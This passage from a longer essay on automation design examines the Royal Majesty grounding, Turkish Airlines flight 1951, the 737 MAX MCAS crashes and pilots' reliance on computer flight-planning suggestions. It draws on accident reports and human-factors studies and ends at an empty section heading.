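The position-fix alarm was supposed to catch bad GPS data. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This worked while the receiver was using satellites. Once both positions came from the same compass and speed log, they drifted together and the alarm could not detect the error, which is known as a common-mode failure.

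The receiver's backup, dead reckoning, made the fault harder to detect. In tests after the accident, a receiver without satellite signals or speed and compass data kept sending its last position. At 19 knots a ship moves 200 metres in about 20 seconds, so a frozen position would have set off the alarm almost at once. The receiver could have used Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land, as its backup, but the cruise line had set it up to use dead reckoning.

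### The evidence that did not come from the GPS

Loran-C showed the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the gap had grown at half a knot, it should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer, who had the final watch, said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

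At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where the map showed the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA, on a bearing of 248 degrees. By the time the ship passed the target at 19:20, the ship had drifted about 15 miles in the same direction, so AR would have appeared where the map showed BA. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from identifying the buoy by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed BA.

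The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and not normally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. At 20:42 a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship and gave its position, which was about 16 miles from where he thought his ship was. The call did not sound urgent and was mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond.

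The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but he told the master that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer acknowledged that report too.

The ship's echo sounder was measuring the depth, and its alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. On this voyage it was still set to 0, the harbour setting. The second officer could have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button. The NTSB estimates that either the usual alarm setting or a look at the depth might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

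He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which left Nantucket off the screen. When the ship swerved at 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at a range of 12 miles and saw the island less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Why the map won

*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the voyage as the crew saw it. It distinguishes available data from observable data, whose significance the crew could readily grasp. The "DR" sign was available for 33 hours, but it was about one-sixth the size of the position digits, and an officer who went to the receiver to copy a position still found one. The Loran coordinates were available too, but working out a distance from two sets of latitude and longitude takes effort. The 14-mile gap would have appeared as a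 difference of about 17 minutes of longitude and 5 of latitude, though even that is hard to mistake for one mile.

The crew's experience also made the map seem trustworthy. In earlier months, the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The map then jumped around the screen, and the position-fix alarm usually sounded. As Lützhöft and Dekker put it, the crew came to believe that "a stable map is a good map". In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna, which mostly fixed the problem. On the last voyage the map was perfectly stable because dead reckoning produces smooth positions.

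Each contrary sign had an easy explanation, since radars do miss buoys and lookouts do report lights that don't matter. Together, the signs were much stronger evidence that the map was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer initially puts the chance of a wrong map at 1 in 1,000, and that each sign is ten times as likely if the map is wrong as if the map is right. One sign raises his estimate to about 1%, which he might reasonably dismiss. Three independent signs raise it to about 50%. If he instead dismisses each sign and returns to his original estimate before the next, his estimate never rises above 1%.

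The signs were also scattered among several people, whereas all of them could see the map. The chief officer did not mention that he had failed to confirm BA by eye, and nobody told the master about the lights.

### What the bridge could have shown

At 19:20, as the ship passed the buoy, a different console could have shown this text beside the ship's symbol: "Estimated from speed and compass. Last satellite fix: yesterday 13:11, 30 hours ago." The track behind the ship would be solid up to the last fix and dashed afterwards. A circle around the ship would show how far off the estimate could be. The Loran position would have its own mark on the chart, 15 miles from the estimated position, with the distance printed between them.

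The radius of the circle would be r = r₀ + ut, where r₀ is the error of the last fix, u is an allowance for drift in knots, and t is the number of hours since the fix. GPS was accurate to about 100 metres, so r₀ hardly matters after the first hour. With u = 0.32, the estimated current alone, the radius at 19:20 would be just under 10 miles, and the circle would not contain the ship's true position. With a cautious u = 1, the radius would be 30 miles, and both the BA and AR buoys would lie well inside the circle. The officer could then see that the radar target might be either buoy. The allowance is an assumption, like the drone's safety margin, but the circle grows as the fix gets older. A 30-mile circle would not fit on a radar screen set to 6 or 12 miles, so the console would need a wider chart.

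A 200-metre limit for the Loran comparison would have caused constant false alarms, because the navigator expected the two systems to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda and by about 500 metres near the US coast. With a 2-mile limit and a Loran error of up to 1 mile, half a knot of drift would have triggered a warning after two to six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

Nobody has tested these displays on a crew in the same situation, so we can only guess which ones the officers would have noticed. A label alone would probably have helped least, because the receiver already had one. The officers copied positions from that screen about 33 times. If they had an independent 10% chance of noticing the label each time, the chance of missing it every time would have been 0.9^33, or about 3%. Either the label was much harder to notice than that, or the officers kept missing it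 for the same reason. They had also seen it often during earlier signal losses. The age of the fix would have been more striking, because those losses lasted minutes and this one had lasted 30 hours.

Showing the two positions on one chart seems the most likely to have worked. The officers were already watching the map, the gap would have grown all day, and they could have seen it without doing any arithmetic. This is close to Lützhöft and Dekker's recommendation of displays that highlight changes, help people anticipate what comes next, and let them spot abnormal patterns at a glance. The second position would have shown the officers where the ship probably was, too. But this crew thought GPS was the better system, so they would also have needed the age of the fix to see that the GPS position was the one to doubt.

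A loud alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it would have been simpler. The NTSB believes it would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. It would probably have been the best remedy for a broken cable, but such an alarm can only sound for faults that the receiver detects.

### Whether better watchkeeping would have been enough

An officer could have discovered the position error by reading the Loran receiver properly, pressing the button for the depth or changing the radar range. The NTSB says that the chief and second officers could have avoided the grounding by following longstanding practice. It also says that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had been properly designed around the people using it. The probable causes it lists include the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design of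 the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act.

Lützhöft and Dekker object that a list of what the officers should have done does not explain what they did. The company told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not say how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C, so an officer could follow the rule and still run aground on the sandbank. Three watch officers and an experienced master all missed the error, which suggests that a more careful crew might also have missed it for a long time.

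But Lützhöft and Dekker go too far when they say that, from the crew's point of view, "there were no warnings". The second officer knew he had not seen BB, and the master's standing orders required him to report that. Instead he said he had seen it. A better display could not have made him tell the truth, but it could have made the master less dependent on his answer. The master visited the bridge twice during that watch and looked at the map both times. If the map had shown two positions 16 miles apart, he could have seen the problem himself.

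### When the satellite signal is false

A GPS receiver can also be wrong while it has a strong signal. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. Hunt (2026) reports in CNN's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region on 28 February 2026, as the war with Iran began. The count comes from Windward, a shipping intelligence firm. Some ships' systems placed them at airports, a nuclear power plant or on Iranian land.

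Most of those positions were obviously false, but an obvious error can still be dangerous because the crew has to find out where the ship really is. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* describes the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which was sailing through the Red Sea in May 2025 when its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground. The salvage took more than five weeks. The published account is much less detailed than the NTSB's on the *Royal Majesty* and omits what else the crew had on their screens. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* quotes the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, who attributes two groundings and a collision in 2025 to satellite interference.

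Spoofing would defeat part of the display imagined above, because the label would still read "satellite fix, one second ago" and the error circle would still be tiny. The second position on the chart would still help. It could come from radar distances to the coast, or from dead reckoning from the last fix the crew trusted, though no longer from Loran-C in American waters, since the United States shut that system down in 2010. Dead reckoning misled the *Royal Majesty*'s crew, but here it would be independent evidence, because a ship making 14 knots cannot move hundreds of miles in a minute.

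The *Royal Majesty*'s position-fix alarm would have detected such a jump immediately. But the autopilot restarted its own estimate from each position it accepted, so the alarm, like the fridge monitor, would probably have missed a false signal whose position drifted away from the true one at half a knot.

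## Turkish Airlines 1951 and the Boeing 737 MAX: automation acting on one faulty sensor

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to find out that their position was wrong, but the crew of an airliner close to the ground may have less than two minutes to notice an error. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul with 135 people on board, lost speed on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway. Nine people died, including the three pilots.

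The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the loss of speed to a height reading of −8 feet. The reading came from the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's trip to the ground and back. That altimeter supplied the captain's screen and the autothrottle, the system that sets engine thrust. The right altimeter, which read correctly, supplied the first officer's screen and the autopilot then in use.

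An altimeter's computer marks each reading as usable or unusable. If the left computer had reported a fault, the autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter. But −8 feet lies within the range the altimeter was designed to report, so the computer marked the reading "normal". The autothrottle used this incorrect mark as designed. The computer also passed its self-test after the crash, and the investigators never found the cause of the error. On the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, the GPS receiver marked its data invalid, but the autopilot did not check the mark.

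In a normal landing, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" just before touchdown and closes the throttles. It does this when the radio height reading is under 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. Flight 1951 met all but the last condition while flying level at 2,000 feet, and met the last when the crew started the descent. The autothrottle then entered retard flare and cut the thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

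### One word for two modes

A strip at the top of each pilot's main screen shows the automation's current modes as abbreviations. The crew had selected a descent at a fixed vertical speed, during which the strip normally shows "MCP SPD", meaning that the autothrottle is holding the speed the pilots set. On this flight, both screens showed "RETARD".

Dekker (2009) explains in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* that the 737 uses the label "RETARD" for two different modes. "Retard descent" closes the throttles for an ordinary descent. The autothrottle then normally moves to another mode that still protects against low speed and lets the pilots move the thrust levers. "Retard flare" does not hold a speed or protect against low speed, and if a pilot pushes the levers forward and lets go, it pulls them back. In an automatic landing the word "FLARE" would also appear, but it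 comes from the autopilot, which on this flight had the correct height and was still following the approach.

The crew had seen a legitimate "RETARD" earlier in the same approach. The later one was still evidence of a fault, because that mode does not belong with a vertical-speed descent. Dekker thinks a first officer on his seventeenth 737 flight was unlikely to recall this readily. The captain, with nearly 11,000 hours on the type, might have known it, but he would have had to look. In a 2001 study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens that Dekker cites, pilots did not look at the mode display during 45% of the automatic changes they expected and 62% of those they did not expect.

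The aircraft's behaviour gave the crew little reason to look. Air traffic control had turned the flight towards the runway late, so it joined the approach 5.5 nautical miles out and about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, which a 737 can do only with the engines near idle, so a working autothrottle would also have closed the throttles.

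### The last hundred seconds

The stick shaker, which vibrates the control columns when the aircraft is close to a stall, started about 95 seconds after the crew began the descent. Both reports round this to 100 seconds.

| Seconds before the stick shaker | What happened |
|---|---|
| 95 | The descent begins, "RETARD" appears and the throttles close |
| 71 | The third pilot tells the captain that they have a radio altimeter failure |
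| 61 | The aircraft reaches the glide path at about 1,300 feet and 169 knots |
| 37 | The crew select landing flaps at about 900 feet, then a speed of 144 knots |
| 24 | The speed falls below 144 knots at about 750 feet |
| 15 | The nose starts to rise beyond its usual angle for an approach |
| 9 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| 0 | The stick shaker starts at about 460 feet and 107 knots |

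For roughly the first 70 to 75 seconds, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. After that, they had about 25 seconds to notice that something was wrong.

Dekker argues that this was especially hard because the evidence was things that did not happen. The aircraft did not stop slowing down, and the mode label did not change. People are much better at noticing a change than its absence. The argument is convincing for the first few seconds after the speed passed 144 knots, but less so for the rest. The recorded speed had been falling by about 0.8 knots a second before that point and fell by about 1.5 afterwards. The nose was also rising, and an amber box flashed for the last nine seconds.

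The crew were running through the landing checklist by then, much later than usual. The Dutch Safety Board says it is unclear why nobody noticed the speed, but it points to the checklist and the display's design. Older cockpits had a round speed dial, so a pilot could recognise a low speed from the angle of the needle, whereas the 737-800 has a moving column of numbers that a pilot has to read. When the captain called out "500 feet", he could have read the height on the right of his screen while the left side showed about 125 knots, which was already 19 knots too slow.

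When the stick shaker activated, the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had immediately applied full thrust and lowered the nose. The first officer apparently pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but the captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet.

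### A failure the crew knew about

The third pilot, a safety pilot on board because the first officer was still in training, told the captain about the altimeter more than a minute before the stick shaker activated. The captain said "okay". The captain already knew about the fault, because a false landing-gear warning had sounded at about 8,400 feet, his screen had shown −8, and he had said "radio altimeter" himself.

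According to Dekker, the crew thought the fault could not affect them. The autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever flight control computer (FCC) was in charge, an arrangement left over from earlier 737s, but no manual or course for pilots mentioned this. The pilots' manual said that two independent altimeters supplied the two FCCs, and the training course said that the autothrottle took its commands from "the FCC". Because the right-hand FCC was in charge, a pilot could reasonably conclude that the autothrottle was using the right altimeter.

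That explains why the captain might have been unworried. It is weaker evidence for Dekker's suggestion that the crew may have deliberately set up the cockpit to isolate the fault. The right autopilot had been on since they left Istanbul, as was natural with the first officer flying. Less than three minutes before the stick shaker activated, the crew also tried to engage the left autopilot, which would have used the bad altimeter. They may have decided to rely on the right-hand side only after that attempt failed, or they may not have thought it through.

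The cockpit also had something close to a disagreement alert. When the crew armed the speed brakes for landing, the difference between the two altimeters' readings lit an amber "speed brake do not arm" light next to the usual green one. The amber light directed the crew to the speed brakes instead of the altimeters. Someone moved the lever in and out of position for nine seconds, until the first officer reported a green light.

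### The same fault on other flights

The same aircraft had gone into the false landing mode on each of the two preceding days. Both crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. After the accident, the Dutch Safety Board learned of four similar flights, which also landed safely. Those four were already on the glide path, where an approach needs some thrust, so closed throttles would soon have looked wrong. This supports the view that descending to the glide path from above hid the fault on flight 1951.

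Successes like these had also reassured Boeing. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two cases of the false mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. The investigators thought Boeing should have told pilots about the fault anyway.

They also blamed how the crew flew the approach. Turkish Airlines required a captain to abandon any approach in cloud that was not stable by 1,000 feet. On flight 1951 the final flaps were not out, the engines were at idle, the speed was high and nobody had done the checklist. Dekker finds no persuasive basis for calling the approach rushed, and notes that crews often continue when an approach seems manageable. Both may be right, but the rule had an advantage over any display, because a crew who followed it would have escaped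 without having to understand the autothrottle.

### The 737 MAX: automation that fought the pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs equipped with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. A small vane on each side of the nose measures this angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of the two on any one flight.

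The Lion Air aircraft's left vane read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS responded to an ordinary climb as if the aircraft were starting to stall. It pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain trimmed it back up with a switch on his control column, but MCAS started again about five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than twenty times. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

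The crew had several warnings. The captain's stick shaker ran for nearly the whole flight, and messages showed that the left and right airspeeds disagreed, as did the altitudes, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both. None of these warnings indicated the vane or MCAS, and the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. The checklist for a runaway tail referred to continuous movement, but this movement stopped every time the captain used his switch.

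The MAX was supposed to have an "AOA DISAGREE" alert for a lasting difference of more than 10 degrees between the vanes. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing had found the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the accident. One reason was that another crew, who had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, had no alert to report. That crew switched off the electric trim and completed the flight, but the symptoms they reported did not lead the engineers to the vane.

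By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots knew about MCAS. The left vane suddenly gave an impossible reading of about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had instructed after the first accident. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, apparently to get the nose up, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing what was wrong was not enough, because they also needed a workable way to take over.

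The New York Times linked these accidents to the one at Amsterdam. Boeing replied, in a version of the story carried by the NZ Herald, that the accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight". That is correct, but in both designs a function that could change the flight path acted on one sensor while a working one on the other side of the aircraft went unused. Boeing had also relied on pilots to recognise the fault. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS movements had not reproduced the stick shaker and the other alerts that a failed vane would set off.

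The two crews had almost opposite problems. The Turkish Airlines crew noticed nothing wrong until the stick shaker started, and a loud warning half a minute earlier might have saved them. The Lion Air crew noticed something was wrong within seconds of take-off and spent the rest of the flight trying to explain what they were feeling, which another unexplained noise would probably have made harder.

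Dekker and Woods describe the general danger as automation that is "wrong, strong and silent". The autothrottle at Amsterdam fits this description well until the last few seconds, when it too counteracted the pilots' inputs. MCAS was silent in a narrower sense. The crew could feel it and see the trim wheels spinning beside their knees, but it gave no indication of what they needed to know, which was that a particular piece of software was moving the tail because of a reading from a particular vane.

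### Silent compensation

Twenty years before Amsterdam, the psychologist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that people blame automation for accidents whose real cause is poor feedback. In his best example, a quiet failure in 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The 747 then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. They had had no time to work out the cause.

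Norman imagines that the captain had given the controls to the first officer instead. As the correction grew, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would have handed over just as much of the flying, but he would have heard about the trouble while it was small.

The information was available, because the autopilot on such an aircraft moves the same control wheel as the pilots do. In another of Norman's cases, an aircraft at 35,000 feet was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the wings level by turning the wheel further and further. Nobody noticed the wheel until the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. Norman concludes that such information has to reach people in a form they will notice. He rejects the obvious method, an alarm for each instrument that sounds at a fixed threshold,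 because such alarms multiply and are often false. He wants continual feedback instead, but admits that "we do not yet know how to do it".

As Flight 1951 lost speed, the right autopilot silently compensated by raising the nose to keep the aircraft on the glide path. It did this correctly, using correct data, so the path towards the runway looked fine while the autothrottle's mistake slowed the aircraft. The autopilot could have reported what it was doing without any information about the faulty altimeter: "Nose 8 degrees up and rising to hold the glide path, speed 15 knots below target."

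Norman's comparison with a human colleague is less convincing. He also describes a commuter flight in 1979 whose captain was incapacitated, and possibly dead, during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low but wasn't concerned when he got no answer, because this captain rarely answered. When United Airlines had captains feign a subtle collapse in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground. Norman is right that these cases show feedback can fail without any automation. But they also show that a human colleague may go quiet or be too junior to interrupt. The three pilots of flight 1951 talked throughout the approach, but none of them mentioned the low speed until the control columns shook.

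### Eighteen incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues (2025), cited earlier, re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to look for such patterns across cases. Woods describes the method as automation-centred process tracing. It follows the behaviour of the automated systems through each event to find where they helped or hindered, whereas accident inquiries often focus on what the crew did and why. It also traces how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved.

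The study found that one automated system can obscure another's misbehaviour, as the autopilot did at Amsterdam. It also found that a system compensating for another's fault can bring the aircraft into an unusual state from which recovery is even harder. The 747 is an older example of this. Protections against failure can themselves fail, the study found, and their false alerts can prompt crews to do the wrong thing. Too many alerts can hide the cue a crew needs for a diagnosis, which fairly describes the Lion Air cockpit.

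The study found that crews may be unable to tell which system has authority over which function, and that changes in the set-up may be hidden from them. Control can return to them late and abruptly. Automation can also misbehave in the busiest phases of a flight, when there is less time than expected to diagnose the problem. Yet the study also found that crews are central to resolving these events, which they do by reconfiguring the automation. The crews who landed safely with the faulty altimeter did this by disconnecting the autothrottle.

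The study can show that these things happen and how, but not how often. Nearly all its findings are about what automation "can" do, which is about as much as eighteen selected events will support. Boeing's figures for the 737 include many cases that such a selection leaves out. For 2008, Boeing estimated 456 cases in which one radio altimeter gave a wrong height with no failure warning. Pilots reported 15 cases in which an altimeter error affected the automatic flight system, and two of these involved the false landing mode. On those numbers, the throttles closed in fewer than one in 200 of the cases without a warning. The true share may be higher, because pilots often did not report the problem. Neither of the two crews who had it in the days before the accident recorded it in the aircraft's log.

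Such a study also depends on the accounts it starts from. Dekker says of his own investigation that you can never fully establish why people did something from the record of what they did. Rayo also helped to write C14, and researchers who expect mismatches between automation and the world will probably find them more readily. Comparing these cases with ordinary flights, or with faults that crews handled easily, would be useful.

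### What a "sensors disagree" alert would add

An alert when two sensors disagree seems the obvious remedy for all three accidents. It is inexpensive, doesn't need a third sensor to determine which of the two is wrong, and could warn the crew early. On flight 1951, the left altimeter started giving wrong readings as the aircraft climbed through about 400 feet after take-off, around three hours before the crash.

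Such an alert leaves the crew to decide which sensor is wrong. This would have been easy with the altimeters, because a height of −8 feet is obviously wrong when the aircraft is at 2,000 feet. A vane that reads 21 degrees too high is harder to judge, because the crew would have to compare it with the aircraft's attitude, speed and climb while the stick shaker was warning of an imminent stall.

More seriously, the alert does not show what the bad sensor is affecting. The crew of flight 1951 already knew about the altimeter fault, so an alert reading "radio altimeters disagree" might have got the same "okay" that the safety pilot got. They had not connected the fault to the autothrottle. A fuller message could have read: "Radio heights disagree: left −8, right 1,950. Autothrottle is using LEFT. Autopilot is using RIGHT." On the MAX, the message could have stated that the nose-down trim was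 using the left vane.

| Display on flight 1951 | Earliest warning before the stick shaker | What the crew would still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Radio altimeters disagree" | About 3 hours | Which systems the fault affects |
| The same, naming the autothrottle as a user of the left altimeter | About 3 hours | When and how the autothrottle might go wrong |
| "LANDING MODE" in place of "RETARD" | 95 seconds | Why it is in that mode |
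| A spoken "airspeed low" below the selected speed | 24 seconds | The cause, though they could add thrust without knowing it |
| The autopilot's report that it is raising the nose unusually far | About 15 seconds | Why the speed is falling |

The crew gets little information about what will happen from the early warnings and little time to think after the late ones. Naming the affected systems seems the most useful addition, because the crew could have read the message during cruise and decided to control the thrust by hand. The message would also have explained several oddities that the crew met separately but that all came from one altimeter: the false landing-gear warning, the left autopilot's refusal to engage, the guidance bars that vanished from the captain's screen and the amber speed-brake light.

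A complete map of sensors and functions would be too much to read during an approach, so the display should show only the functions that use the disputed sensor, starting with those that control the flight path. The display also has to match the wiring. The 737 training course included a picture of the left flight control computer connected to the autothrottle, but no picture for the right computer. A display with the same omission would have misled the crew just as badly.

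Boeing told the Dutch Safety Board that it had not given pilots a checklist for this fault because a checklist needs an identifiable failure with an alert to start it, and because the fault was too complex for one list to cover every situation. A message naming the affected functions would supply the alert and reduce the complexity, since the crew could stop using those functions without diagnosing the fault.

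Crews would start to ignore the alert if it were often false or trivial. The accident aircraft recorded 148 wrong radio heights in 1,143 flights, or about one for every eight flights, and nearly all had no consequence. But the number was so high partly because there was no alert. One pilot who had experienced the false landing mode on an earlier flight did not report it because no warning flag had appeared. If engineers had received a report about every eighth flight, they would have had a stronger reason to find the cause. The alert might therefore have helped engineers more than pilots, as it might have with the Lion Air vane.

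Engineers can also program the automation to respond when its sensors disagree. From 2006, new 737s had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two radio heights were within 20 feet of each other. The update was incompatible with about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and tests after the accident showed that it could not always prevent the mode from engaging wrongly. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and the disagreement alert now works on every MAX. Keeping the system off is safer than relying on a pilot to overcome its movement of the tail. But the crew lose a function in flight, so they still need a display that shows which function is off and which sensor caused the loss.

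## Flight-planning and blood-bank advisers outside their competence

The autothrottle on flight 1951 could close the throttles by itself. An advisory program only makes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to follow it, so a wrong answer ought to do less harm. Designers of expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists to a particular case, usually relied on this safeguard. They knew their rules were incomplete and expected users to catch the bad answers, but this works only if users can tell which answers are bad.

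### An answer with little to judge it by

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes a session with a hypothetical computer consultant of that period. The user starts the program and enters the data it requires. The program then gives an answer, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides the answer. The user has to both supply the program with data and filter out its mistakes, but the design gives her little help in finding them.

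The program also determines which facts affect its advice. Woods cites a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them, in the hope that they would accept its answers more readily. With such a system, the runner's nurse could type "marathon runner", see the words on the screen, and get advice that didn't depend on them.

Confidence scores could also mislead. Many programs calculated scores that supported only a ranking, but displayed them as if the size of the differences between them was meaningful. A user who sees 0.8 beside one diagnosis and 0.4 beside another will probably think the first is twice as likely, when the scores show only that it is more likely.

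The user remains responsible for the outcome, but her only practical choices are to accept the program's answer or reject it. Woods calls this a double bind. She may reject everything, or she may never override the program because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for her. He suggests using signal detection theory to measure how well people filter answers, because it distinguishes between the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and a general tendency to accept answers. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a user accepts 90% of its answers at random. On average, she rejects one of the ten wrong answers and nine of the ninety right ones. Her acceptance rate matches the program's accuracy, but her checking has probably made the results worse.

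### A route between two thunderstorms

Woods noted in 1985 that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at this filtering. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested it with thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used a planning tool to decide how to handle four flights that had run into bad weather. One screen mapped the aircraft, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Another gave the fuel, time and distance for up to four routes.

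Ten pilots used each of the tool's three versions. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking navigation points one after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version had both functions and also suggested a route as soon as the case began, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

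Layton and colleagues chose the third case to expose a weakness in the tool, which treated the weather forecast as certain. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The tool therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, but summer storms in Texas are very changeable, and these two could have grown together. A western route was better, and the tool would propose it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation. But the map showed the eastern route only as a line clear of the forecast storms.

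| Pilots out of ten who ... | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: missed the more efficient northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", meaning four pilots against one. If five of those twenty pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they had, chance alone would put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15% of the time, so the third case is weak evidence by itself.

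The first case is much stronger evidence that a suggestion influences what people choose, although the suggestion did no harm there. All thirty pilots went north around a line of storms. Of the twenty who could get a route from the computer, eighteen chose the one it proposed, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six of the ten stayed further from the storms.

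Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, add evidence from 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. They conclude that seeing a recommendation early in their own evaluation can significantly influence how people assess the situation and compare alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

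### What the suggestion changed

Seeing a suggestion mostly did not lead pilots to open fewer weather displays. In the San Antonio case, all thirty opened the radar picture, and Layton and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in the information they called up. The groups differed in how closely they examined that information and what they were trying to decide at the time.

Layton and colleagues could trace this in the first case because the pilots thought aloud. A pilot who was sketching had to choose each leg of the route separately. At one navigation point he could continue east or turn towards the destination, and he had to look closely at that part of the map to choose. He saw that the direct leg ran close to the forecast storm, which made him wonder what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted, and he picked the wider route. Eighteen of the twenty pilots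 with the other versions looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and concluded it was fine. Many of them never displayed the individual airways.

Both groups had the same forecast and the same map. Sketching led one group to the place where an error in the forecast would matter, so those pilots asked whether it might be wrong. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. The word describes the result but not the feature of the tool that caused it, so it does not help a designer decide what to change.

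The San Antonio case supports them on this. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route, so they were not accepting the computer's answer blindly. But several of them looked at the computer's eastern route, constructed a western one, and rejected the western one because they found moderate turbulence along its last third. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the eastern one without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

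The designers expected automatic suggestions to discourage thought about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee this effect in the first case. They admit that, like the pilots in the automatic group, they had not thought enough about what the weather might do.

A display could draw attention to forecast error without making anyone sketch. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in the forecast position of a storm's edge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 miles. The storm then has about a 31% chance of reaching a route that passes 10 miles from the forecast edge, and about a 2% chance of reaching one that passes 40 miles away. Both routes look clear on a map that draws the forecast as a sharp outline. A map with a shaded margin around each storm would show the difference, particularly if it opened at the point where the suggested route came closest to a storm.

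### The cost of leaving people to work alone

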